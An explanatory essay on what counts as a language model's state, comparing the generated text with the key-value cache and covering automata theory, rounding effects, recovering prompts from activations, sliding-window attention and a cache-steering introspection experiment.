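# What counts as the state of a language model

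## What is a state, and how does a language model generate text?

In computer science and control engineering, the state of a system is the information about its past needed to work out how it will respond to future input. For example, a combination lock that has received the first two of its three correct digits is in a different state from one that has received none, because entering the correct third digit will open only the first lock. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also has a past, which is the text it has received and produced so far. What counts as its state is less obvious. Candidates include the text itself, the numbers the network computes from the text, the random draws that pick each word, and things outside the model such as files and databases. Researchers and engineers use "state" for nearly all of these, often without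 saying which they mean.

*State-space Models*, a lecture for an MIT course on control (Frazzoli, 2011), defines the state at time t₁ as the information needed, together with the input between t₁ and t₂, to predict the output at t₂ uniquely, for every later t₂. The definition doesn't require the past to be recoverable from the state, and a small state usually discards most of the past. It also allows infinitely many choices of state for the same system, some more compact than others.

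### A machine with one bit of memory

Automata theory studies abstract machines that read a string of symbols one at a time. *Finite-State Machines* (Erickson, 2025), lecture notes from the University of Illinois, lists the five parts of a finite automaton: an alphabet of input symbols, a finite set of states, a transition rule that takes the current state and the next symbol to a new state, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The machine accepts the string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends, and rejects it otherwise. The modern form of this definition goes back to *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959), which treats the machine as a black box. A table of its transitions describes essentially everything the machine does, however many wires, tubes or relays it contains.

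A Mealy machine produces an output at every step instead of a single answer at the end. It is named after Mealy, who wrote *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955). nLab's *Mealy machine* defines it as having states, input symbols and output symbols, with one function giving the next state and another giving the output. A language model also produces an output after every token, so a Mealy machine is a closer analogue than a machine that answers only at the end.

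Erickson's simplest worked example is a machine that detects whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". Reading a 1 flips the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the string 00101110100, the states after each symbol are even, even, odd, odd, even, odd, even, even, odd, odd, odd. The machine accepts the string because it ends in "odd". It becomes a Mealy machine if it also prints the new parity after each symbol.

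Now write 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd". The transition rule becomes a line of arithmetic: from state q, on reading symbol a, go to (q + a) mod 2, the remainder after dividing by 2. Erickson proves by induction on the length of the string that a machine starting in any state q and reading any string w ends in

(q + the number of 1s in w) mod 2.

This is true for the empty string. Suppose it is true for a string x, and put a symbol a in front of x. Reading the longer string ax adds a and then the number of 1s in x, and their sum is the number of 1s in ax.

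The formula also shows why the rest of the past is irrelevant, since it contains only the present state and the future input. A machine that has read 11101101 and a machine that has read nothing are both in "even". The input 01 takes both to "odd", and any other string also takes them both to the same state. No future input can reveal how long the first string was or where its 1s were. Park and Choi (2026) state the general point in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* that once two prefixes reach the same state, their other differences no longer matter to that computation. They use the idea as a precedent and do not claim that language models are built as automata.

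The machine needs at least one bit here, because with a single state it would have to give the same answer after 1 as after 11. But a machine that stored the whole string and recounted the 1s at each step would give identical answers, and its stored string would also satisfy Frazzoli's definition. Erickson gives a less extreme example, a machine that checks whether the substring 11 has appeared. The straightforward construction has fourteen states, which he reduces to six and then to three. So behaviour alone does not determine how large a state a device keeps. Which input histories the device treats alike is a further question, and it applies to language models too.

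### One token through a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that read a sequence and predict what comes next. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, is tiny by current standards, but it is a convenient example because *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes its whole computation and gives the dimensions.

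The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. It predicts the next token from a sequence of tokens called its context. The context window is the maximum length of that sequence, here 1,024 tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives about 100,000 as typical for recent models. In Pakniyat's formulation, when a text outgrows the window, the oldest tokens are dropped.

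The model first embeds each token by looking up its vector of 768 numbers in a learned table and adding a second learned vector for the token's position. The result is a grid with one row per token. The grid then goes through the network's twelve blocks in order, each with an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running contents of the rows the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

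Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has twelve parallel heads, and each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers for every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the corresponding values. A mask sets the weight on every later position to zero, so no information flows from a token to those before it. The perceptron then processes each row separately, widening it to 3,072 numbers and bringing it back to 768.

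One run through all twelve blocks is a forward pass, and the numbers computed along the way are the activations. Because of the mask, adding a token at the end never changes the keys and values of the tokens before it, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. For GPT-2-small, the cache holds 12 × 2 × 768, or 18,432, numbers for every token in the context. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on more efficient ways to handle long documents, divides generation into a "prefill" phase, which computes the cache for the whole prompt, and a "decode" phase, which produces the response and appends to the cache token by token. Pakniyat proves that this cache is an exact state in the control engineer's sense.

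After the last block the model takes the final row, the one belonging to the latest token, and computes from it a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, become probabilities through the softmax function:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, a setting the user chooses. In Krishnamurthy's example, the vocabulary has three tokens, and their scores after "The dog chased" are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. They become 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19 at temperature 2, so a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. (Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46 for "cat" at these two settings, which do not follow from the scores.) As the temperature approaches zero, the probability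 of picking the top token approaches 1.

The software then selects one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the token to the context and repeats the procedure until the model produces a special end token or the sequence reaches a length limit. During generation, the user's prompt is the first part of the sequence, and the model processes it the same way as the tokens generated after it.

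### Three clocks

Several things in this process change step by step, at different rates. Pakniyat criticizes earlier work in control theory for conflating two of them, and distinguishes three counts, which one can think of as clocks.

The shortest time step is one block, and GPT-2-small takes twelve of these steps in each forward pass. The residual stream carries over from each step to the next, with no new input and no randomness. Rabin and Scott considered a similar case in 1959, with machines that could pass through several intermediate states between reading one symbol and the next. They decided that they needed to remember only the last of these states. By that convention, all the block steps in a forward pass belong to a single transition. The convention fits transformers slightly less well than it fitted relays, because every block stores keys and values in the cache that later passes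 use.

The next clock ticks once per token. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the process to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds to what it was when they came in. In each interval they can read the board and add one word, so any progress has to go through the board. For Levy and colleagues, the tokens are like the board. They are the only carrier of information from one cycle to the next, because the cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from them. Viewed one token at a time, GPT-2-small is formally a finite-state machine if one treats its random draws as inputs. It has roughly 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full-length contexts, which is finite but far too many to list in a transition table.

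Krishnamurthy follows standard usage in calling the vector at one position after a given layer a "hidden state". The final layer's vector at the latest position determines the probabilities of the next token, but the token after that also depends on the keys and values of all the earlier positions. By Frazzoli's definition, a single hidden state is therefore generally only part of a state.

The slowest clock ticks when something outside the model intervenes, either because a user sends a message or because the model calls a tool such as a search engine or a calculator. In Pakniyat's description, the model emits a token that signals a tool call, generation stops, the external program runs, and its result goes into the context before generation resumes. The number of tokens between two ticks can't be known in advance.

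Developers most often meet the word "state" at this clock. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude describes its interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", on a page about managing "conversation state". The two terms are compatible because a conversation has a state, which the developer's program stores by default and sends with each request. Within one request, the model may step through thousands of states at the token clock. Anthropic also has a trial feature that keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side until five minutes after the last request. The model still needs the history, but Anthropic stores it instead of the developer's program.

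### What to leave out of the state

The parity machine's transition rule is a table with four entries. In GPT-2-small, the corresponding rule is the computation described above, including its roughly 124 million weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights depend on the training data, much as the parity table depends on its designer. They belong to the rule because they stay the same throughout generation, whatever text the model is given, and so can't distinguish one conversation's history from another's. The temperature also belongs to the rule, provided nobody changes it during generation.

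The weights can be left out of the state only while they are fixed. Krishnamurthy describes continual learning, in which developers keep training a small set of added parameters on new text after deployment. If a system updated its weights from its own conversations as it ran, the weights would depend on what it had read and would have to count as state. Park and Choi similarly tie their definition of equivalent inputs to the model's current parameters, because learning may change which inputs the model treats as equivalent.

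A model's state is also distinct from the state of whatever the text is about. If the context contains the line "17 × 24 = 398", that line is part of the model's state and will influence what comes next, even though the product is 408. Pakniyat separates the two by adding a function that extracts the claimed answer from the context for comparison with a reference value. Tools add another way for the two to differ. If a model lists the files in a folder and someone then deletes one, the folder has changed but the context has not. Powell, in *State variables*, a guide to how different fields use the term, allows a state to have physical, informational and belief components. In those terms, a false belief about the folder can be part of the state of the system that holds it.

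In everyday speech, "state" can also mean a state of mind, made up of moods, beliefs and intentions, but the technical term implies none of these. Erickson's examples include the Swiss railway clock, a machine with 720 states, one for each minute its hands can show, and a single input, the tick. Levy and colleagues warn against a related mistake with language models, which is to read the tokens a model writes before its answer as a record of someone thinking. A state only has to contain what the next step needs, and quite different computations can lead to the same state. Finding a language model's computational state would not answer whether it has mental states.

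These distinctions matter when deciding what to save. An engineer who wants to recompute the probabilities behind a bad answer needs the exact context, the weights and the settings. To reproduce the same words, the engineer also needs the random draws. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide says that outputs can differ from request to request by default, and that setting a seed, a starting value for the random numbers, gives partial control. If the model used tools, the log must also include their results, and rerunning the tools may require a copy of the files or databases they acted on. A researcher studying the network's internal workings might save only the final vector at each position, which is enough to recover the next-token probabilities, but not to resume the run from the middle without the text or the cache.

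## Is the state the text or the cached activations?

Software that has stopped in the middle of an answer can resume from either the text so far or the key-value cache. Both therefore look like candidates for the model's state, though the text is a list of tokens and the cache is millions of numbers. For an ordinary transformer whose text still fits in its context window, they carry the same information, apart from some rounding complications.

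### The text as a Markov chain

Write sₜ for the context after t steps and wₜ₊₁ for the token that the software samples next. Pakniyat puts the whole of generation into one line:

sₜ₊₁ = Π_T(sₜ ∘ wₜ₊₁)

The symbol ∘ appends the new token to the context, and Π_T keeps only the last T tokens. In GPT-2-small, T is 1,024. The probabilities for wₜ₊₁ depend only on sₜ, so the probabilities for the next context do too, which makes the sequence of contexts a Markov chain. The chain has a finite number of states because the vocabulary and the window are both finite.

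*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) had already proved this for any model that predicts tokens from a bounded context, whatever network it contains. Its smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts. From 01 the chain can go to 010 or 011. From 010 it must drop the leading 0, so it goes to 100 or 101. Each row of the 14-by-14 transition table therefore has only two nonzero entries. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model on a string of 40 digits and filled in the table by prompting it with the possible contexts.

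Nobody could write out this table for GPT-2-small. The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, so there are 50,257¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴, full-length contexts. All the shorter contexts together add only 0.002 percent. The weights are a compact rule for computing any row of the table on demand.

Each step lengthens the text until it fills the window, so a shorter context can never recur. Once the window is full, every later context is full-length too. The softmax gives every token some probability, so any full-length context can lead to any other within T steps. Zekri and colleagues use this to prove that the chain has a single long-run distribution over contexts, regardless of the prompt. Their toy model needed about 300 steps to reach this distribution at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps.

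For larger models they offer a bound. After n steps, the remaining distance from the long-run distribution is at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/T⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full-length context to another in exactly T steps. In GPT-2-small those probabilities have to sum to one over 10⁴⁸¹⁴ destinations, so ε can't be larger than 10⁻⁴⁸¹⁴. With an ε that small, the bound gives no reason to expect the prompt's influence to fade within any run that anyone will ever make.

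### Why greedy decoding must cycle

In greedy decoding the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so each context has exactly one successor. Pakniyat uses the pigeonhole principle to show that such a run must eventually enter a cycle. If there are N possible contexts, then after N steps the run has visited N + 1 of them, counting the first, so at least one must have occurred twice. Because the same context always leads to the same successor, the run then repeats the steps between those two occurrences indefinitely. The argument holds only if the software breaks ties by a fixed rule, no user or tool adds new input, and the run doesn't stop at an end token.

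Text can start looping before the state does. Suppose GPT-2-small has written "tick tock" thirty times and each word is one token. The context is still growing, so no state has repeated, and the model could in principle write something else after the fortieth pair. Once the window is filled with 512 such pairs and the next two tokens are "tick" and "tock" again, the run alternates between two contexts forever. The context is identical after 600 pairs and after 6,000, so the model can't count pairs beyond its window.

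Pakniyat calls the repetitive loops of greedy decoding a direct consequence of this result. That seems too strong, because the proof allows a run to pass through about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ contexts before it repeats one. It doesn't explain why a model starts looping after fifty words, which depends on the probabilities the model has learned.

### Why the latest token is not enough

The latest token alone can't be the state, with the text as just the path that led to it. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" end in the same token but need different continuations. Similarly, the inputs 1 and 11 end in the same symbol but leave the parity machine in different states.

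Krishnamurthy describes a language model as an autoregressive model of order Δ, in which the next token depends on up to Δ earlier ones. The standard way to turn such a process into a Markov chain is to treat the whole block of Δ tokens as the state. Physicists similarly include a thrown ball's velocity in its state, because its position alone doesn't determine where it goes next.

The strongest claim for the text is the one behind the whiteboard comparison, that the tokens are "the only persistent artifact" of generation. Levy and colleagues write each step as

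Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where M is the model, ⊕ attaches its new token to the text, and M is a pure function, one whose output depends only on its input. (Sampling is random, so they count the random seed as part of the input.) On this account the activations exist only within a step, and the next step creates them afresh from the text.

Levy and colleagues allow for the key-value cache, so their claim is about information rather than hardware. It is correct if rerunning the text always regenerates the cache exactly. It is false as a description of a running server, because the cache stays in memory from one token to the next.

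### Why the cache is enough

Pakniyat proves that a model can regenerate the cache from the text and that, when a new token arrives, the model can continue using only the cache and that token.

1. The grid of embeddings gains a row for w at the bottom. The rows above stay the same, because each depends only on its own token and position.
2. Inside a block, the model normalizes each row and computes its query, key and value separately from the other rows. The old rows therefore keep their old keys and values.
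3. The causal mask sets the score between every old row and w to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so w gets no weight in the old rows' attention, and their attention outputs stay the same.
4. The perceptron and the additions to the residual stream also work row by row, so the old rows leave the block exactly as they did before w arrived. The same reasoning then applies to the next block, and so on through all twelve.
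5. The new row needs only its own numbers and the old keys and values to pass through every block and yield the scores for the next token.

Writing Xₙ for the cache after n tokens and z for the scores, the result is a pair of functions:

Xₙ₊₁ = φ(Xₙ, w)  and  z = η(Xₙ, w)

These are the two functions of a Mealy machine, with tokens as its input symbols and scores as its output. The cache also meets Frazzoli's definition of a state, because the cache and the future tokens together determine all future scores. When the software has just sampled w, the cache doesn't yet include it, so an engineer who wants to resume from that moment has to save w along with the cache.

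Pakniyat also calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic" of the past. The proof shows that the cache is sufficient but not that it is minimal, and the text is smaller. The proof also assumes that the text only grows, so it doesn't cover dropped tokens or an edited cache.

Levy and colleagues' whiteboard comparison can mislead, as step 5 shows. Their imagined person loses every unwritten thought when the ten seconds are up. In a transformer, the new row attends to keys and values from earlier positions, which can include intermediate results that never became words. If the cache is deleted, rerunning the text produces those results again.

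### Rounding

Pakniyat describes the match between cached and recomputed scores as a "bit-level mathematical identity". That is right for exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the results of two experiments on real models conflict on how much the rounding matters.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested six models with 135 million to 4 billion weights. Each model greedily generated 30 tokens with a cache, then did so again without one, rerunning the whole text for every token. All 30 tokens matched in all six models. The runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

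*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared 31,500 pairs of runs on school mathematics problems, one with a cache and one without, using three models with 2 to 7 billion weights at 16-bit precision. The two texts differed in every pair, even under greedy decoding.

Their explanation is that the two programs add the same numbers in different orders. In 16-bit arithmetic, the order can change the result. The format they used can't represent 2,049, for example, so (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Such an error changes a greedy choice only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. But after one token changes, the two runs are continuing different texts, and their outputs can differ as much as any two texts.

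To test the explanation, Chodavarapu and Xu repeated the comparison on 600 problems per model with 32-bit numbers, and no tokens differed. In the same comparison with 16-bit numbers, about 1.1 percent of tokens differed, which is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the 100 percent. In the main experiment, the activations of Mistral's two runs were almost unrelated after the first layer. It is hard to see how the rounding errors they measured, which were 0.036 percent, could cause this so early, so the two programs may also have differed in some other way.

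The test by Qasim and colleagues is too short to settle the matter. If 1.1 percent of tokens differed at random, a run of 30 tokens would match completely about seven times in ten, and six such runs would all match about one time in seven. Qasim and colleagues also used different hardware and a different 16-bit format.

With exact arithmetic, the text alone determines the cache, but on real hardware the cache also depends on the order in which the program adds numbers. That order is part of the transition rule, as the weights are. To replay a run exactly, an engineer needs the same software path as well as the same model and text.

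### Getting the text back from the activations

If two different texts could produce the same cache, the cache would hold less information than the text. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, almost surely, no two different prompts that fit in the context window share even the final layer's vector at the last token, which in GPT-2-small is only 768 numbers, so their caches must differ too. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

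The proof takes any two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a convergent power series describes it exactly, so the distance function is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area.

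The difference between the two prompts' last vectors is not zero everywhere if at least one setting of the weights separates them. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the blocks, so that the last vector is just an embedding plus a position. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the end. The set of weights that makes this pair collide therefore has zero volume. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights that makes at least one pair collide also has zero volume, and randomly chosen initial weights avoid it with probability one.

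After any finite number of gradient descent steps, the probability that training has pushed the weights into that set, and so caused a collision, is still zero. A step can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to smooth optimizers such as Adam. It also lists cases the argument doesn't cover, including clipped gradients and low-precision updates. Both are common in practice, so the theorem is about an idealized form of training.

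It also assumes numbers with unlimited digits. GPT-2-small's last-token vector has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each have at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ combinations, or about 10³⁶⁹⁹. The model has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length contexts, so some of them must share a vector, although nobody may ever come across such a pair. Recent models have wider vectors but much longer context windows, so the shortfall is larger. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, while a text of 100,000 tokens can need more than a million.

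Searches for collisions among ordinary prompts have found none. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted two vectors as a collision if the distance between them was below 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

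For a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. That count fits Gemma 3 1B, one of the two models tested, but GPT-2-small has a smaller vocabulary and would give about 13 billion by the same method. These tests cover a negligible share of the possible contexts, but they suggest that collisions are not a practical problem at ordinary precision. The threshold for a collision is a choice, though, and two vectors separated by just more than that threshold would be hard to tell apart if there were any noise.

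Coarser rounding eventually produces collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 and 4 bits and found none. Von Strauss rounded the activations themselves, which merges nearby vectors directly. He found no collisions at 8 bits and a few at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. A collision is also easy to build by hand. If two vocabulary entries are given the same embedding, prompts that differ only in those two tokens become indistinguishable.

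Nikolaou and colleagues also recover prompts in practice, with an algorithm called SIPIT that needs the model's weights and one layer's vectors at every position. To find the first token, it tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the first vector. It then keeps that token fixed and looks for the second, and so on. For a prompt of n tokens, this takes at most n times 50,257 trials in GPT-2-small, and usually far fewer, because SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

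Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released SIPIT code on 100 ten-token pieces of web text and recovered all of them, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method searches among continuous vectors and picks a token only at the end. At its most thorough setting, it recovered 97.5 percent of 200 prompts exactly.

Nobody in this work recovers a prompt from the last vector alone, though Nikolaou and colleagues argue that it is possible in principle and leave an efficient method to future research. That gap doesn't matter for comparing the text with the cache, because the cache has entries for every position. Once the earlier tokens are known, the 18,432 numbers for the next position only have to distinguish 50,257 candidates, so the pigeonhole problem doesn't arise. The evidence that a cache preserves its text is therefore stronger than the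 evidence that the last vector does. Nikolaou and colleagues also point out that a company that stores users' activations is in effect storing what they typed, which matters for privacy.

### Two kilobytes or 38 megabytes

Two bytes are enough to identify one of 50,257 tokens, so a full context of 1,024 tokens takes up about 2 kilobytes. The cache for the same context has 18,432 × 1,024 numbers, almost 19 million. At two bytes each, they take up about 38 megabytes.

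The cache is 18,432 times as large as the text but holds no more information about the past. The text determines the cache, so there are at most as many possible caches as texts, and a two-kilobyte label would be enough to tell them all apart. The other 38 megabytes store the results of computations that the model would otherwise have to repeat for every token.

Qasim and colleagues propose storing something between the text and the cache. A layer's keys and values are fixed projections of the residual-stream vectors that enter it, so one could store those vectors and compute the keys and values when needed. For Gemma 3 4B, they report that this takes 5 kilobytes per token, compared with 136 for the cache. The 5-kilobyte figure assumes that one vector per token is enough for every layer. But each layer projects a different vector, so a single stored vector is enough only if it comes from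 the bottom of the network and the software reruns the blocks above it. That vector is the token's embedding, which holds the same information as the text but takes more space.

In another experiment, they ran one prompt about the language of France and another about the capital of Australia, then replaced the first run's residual stream with the second's. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they replaced it at. This had to happen, because from that layer on the computation is the same as in the second run. The result confirms that the code works as described, but it isn't evidence that the state is the residual stream rather than the text or the cache.

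Unlike the cache, the text can move between models. A developer can switch to a new version halfway through a conversation and give it the same transcript. The new version couldn't use the old cache, because the keys and values in it were computed with the old weights.

### What "stateless" can mean

When Levy and colleagues call the steps of generation stateless, they mean that M is a pure function. One can test this by stopping a run after any token, deleting everything except the text, and restarting on another machine with the same weights and settings. The probabilities for the next token should be the same as before, up to rounding. A transformer passes this test as long as the whole text fits in the window and nobody has altered the cache, so "stateless" is accurate in that sense.

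The process of generation has a state, because the context changes with every token and affects everything that comes later. A model can be called "stateless" even though the server normally keeps the cache in memory between tokens. The parity machine's rule is also a pure function that stores nothing, but the machine still has to keep its one bit.

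## When does the internal state hold something the text does not?

The proof that the cache and the text carry the same information assumes that the text only grows and that nobody alters the cache. Software often breaks the first assumption by dropping old tokens to save memory. Researchers break the second when they write vectors into a model's activations, and some designs pass numbers from step to step without writing any tokens. In some of these cases an engineer can still rebuild the state from a longer transcript, but in others the engineer also needs data that was never text.

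### Dropped tokens

In sliding-window attention, each position attends only to itself and a fixed number of positions just before it, so the software can delete the cache entries of tokens outside the window. But the model computed the remaining entries while the deleted ones were still in the cache, so the remaining entries may contain information copied from them.

Three tokens, two layers and a window of two are enough to show the effect. Suppose each position holds a single number, and each layer adds the number at the previous position to it, as an attention head would if it put all its weight there. Position 1 has nothing before it and keeps its number. The first token is either "yes", whose number is 1, or "no", whose number is 0. The other two tokens are the same in both cases, and their numbers are 0. If the first token is "yes", the numbers are:

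| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the first token is "no", every number is 0. The bottom number at position 3 determines the prediction, so the prediction depends on the first token even though position 3 can't attend to position 1. Layer 1 copies the information to position 2, and layer 2 copies it from there to position 3. The prediction still depends on the first token if that token's entries are deleted before the third token arrives, because the second layer's entry for position 2 already contains the 1.

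If the software instead throws away the cache and reruns the network on the last two tokens, the result is 0 whichever word came first, because both tokens have the number 0. The rerun therefore loses the difference between the two histories that the surviving cache had preserved.

The trace is gone by the fourth token. That token, also with the number 0, can read only position 3, which holds 0 after layer 1. Position 3 holds a 1 after layer 2, but no third layer reads it. DeLise and Cromelin derive the general limit in *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026). Before the first layer, a position depends only on its own token. Each layer with a window of W can bring in information from W − 1 positions further back, so L layers reach back L(W − 1) positions, which is 2 in the example. For a model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096, *Mistral 7B* (2023) gives a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens.

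This is why Pakniyat's two results don't simply combine. The Markov chain keeps only the last T tokens, which is correct for software that reruns the network on those tokens at every step. Such software can't reuse its cache, because removing the oldest token changes the entries of the tokens after it. The exact-cache proof covers software that reuses its cache, but only while the text grows. Neither result covers software that keeps the cache and also drops the oldest entries, in which case the cache is still a state but the tokens in the window are not.

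Keeping more text makes the process a Markov chain again. The last three tokens are enough in the example, and the last L(W − 1) + 1 are enough in general. The surviving cache therefore reflects text older than the window, and an engineer with the full transcript and the deletion rule can recompute it. Some methods delete entries by importance instead of age, keeping those that have received the most attention. An entry can then survive for the whole run, so no fixed number of recent tokens is enough, though the full transcript still is. Qasim and colleagues call the cache a shortcut that software can always recompute, which is true only if the software has kept everything that went into the cache.

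A trained model may not use a route just because it exists. DeLise and Cromelin gave five open-weight models, with 0.5 to 30 billion weights, a cache of 512 positions. Each prompt stated a secret code, continued with filler about trees, roads and weather, and then asked for the code. The model had to rank the right code above three others, so guessing would score 25 percent. At the first distance where the final position could no longer attend to the code itself, the scores were 32 percent for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 47 percent for Qwen2.5 3B, 82 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 97 percent for Mistral 7B and 100 percent for Muse Glimmer 30B. When the software instead reran the last window from scratch, with the code just outside it, the average score was 24.4 percent.

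A second version used a longer phrase to introduce the code. With the code eight tokens further back, Mistral still scored 89 percent and Muse Glimmer 96, while Llama dropped to 56 and both Qwen models were near chance. Mistral and Muse Glimmer have sliding windows in their published designs, and DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with such windows might teach a model to pass information along. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) cites other evidence that sliding windows make models more likely to learn dependencies beyond the window. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only five models and one was much larger than the rest.

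The effect seems to fade long before the theoretical limit. In *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models* (2026), models recalled 97 to 98 percent of facts still in the cache, but only 26 percent, about chance, at twice the window's length. The paper attributes this to deleted tokens having no path to later predictions. That can't be right in general, because any network with three or more layers and a window of ordinary size can reach back twice the window's length. More likely, the path exists but the models make little use of it at that distance.

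Keeping the first few tokens didn't help recall either. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that models put much of their attention on the first tokens whatever those tokens mean, and that deleting their entries badly damages prediction, while retaining them repairs the damage. In the recall experiments, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 5.40 times its short-text level after 128,000 tokens with a plain window, but only to 1.04 times with the first tokens retained. But the first tokens came before the fact the model had to recall, so the causal mask kept that fact out of their entries, and the model could go on writing fluently without any access to it.

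In a more practical case, from *MEMENTO* (2026), a model reasons in blocks, writes a short summary of each block and then loses access to the block. It keeps the summary's cache entries, which it computed while it could still read the block. The model scored 66.1 percent on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. When the researchers kept the words of each summary but recomputed its entries without the block, the score fell to 50.8 percent. The entries probably carried results that the words left out, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop this explains, since the model may also do worse with entries of an unfamiliar kind.

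### Editing the cache

The information in dropped tokens was once text, but an edit to the cache can add information that no token in the conversation produced. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues made such an edit to the cache of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers, and then asked the model about it.

They used nine concepts, among them death, bread and programming. For each they computed a steering vector, a direction in the activations that makes the model talk about the concept when someone adds it during generation. They obtained it by comparing the activations for "Please talk about" the concept with those for "Please talk about anything". Each trial then had four steps:

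1. They ran the model on a fixed first message and a fixed reply, adding the vector in layers 21 to 42, and stored the cache.
2. They removed the vector.
3. They appended a question about whether the model detected an injected thought, followed by the words "The answer is".
4. They read off the probability that the next token would be "yes".

The control trials used the same words without the vector. The model wrote nothing while the vector was active, so its answers couldn't have been based on odd text produced under the vector's influence. Any difference in answers between the two kinds of trial had to come through the cached keys and values of the first turn.

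When the prompt accurately described the injection but gave no other help, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explained how the cache carries information forward and included the abstract of an earlier paper on introspection. The probability rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

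They tried 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of document. With the accurate description alone, accuracy averaged over injected and clean trials was 50.1 percent, which is chance. The best prompt reached 84 percent. It combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with a document of meaningless filler text, so understanding the mechanism can't explain its higher accuracy. In a smaller replication on Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

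A "yes" is also weaker evidence of detection than it looks. The injection hardly shifted answers to easy questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, but it shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, it shifted those answers more than it shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts.

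Asking the model which concept was injected gives better evidence. The researchers gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts, reshuffled between runs, and asked for a number. They read the answer from a layer near the end with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output step to earlier activations. With the best prompt, the answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. The readout picked programming 99.9 percent of the time when it was the injected concept, death 89 percent and truth 86 percent, but never cats or bread. The signal faded in the last few layers, so the model's actual output contained less of this information.

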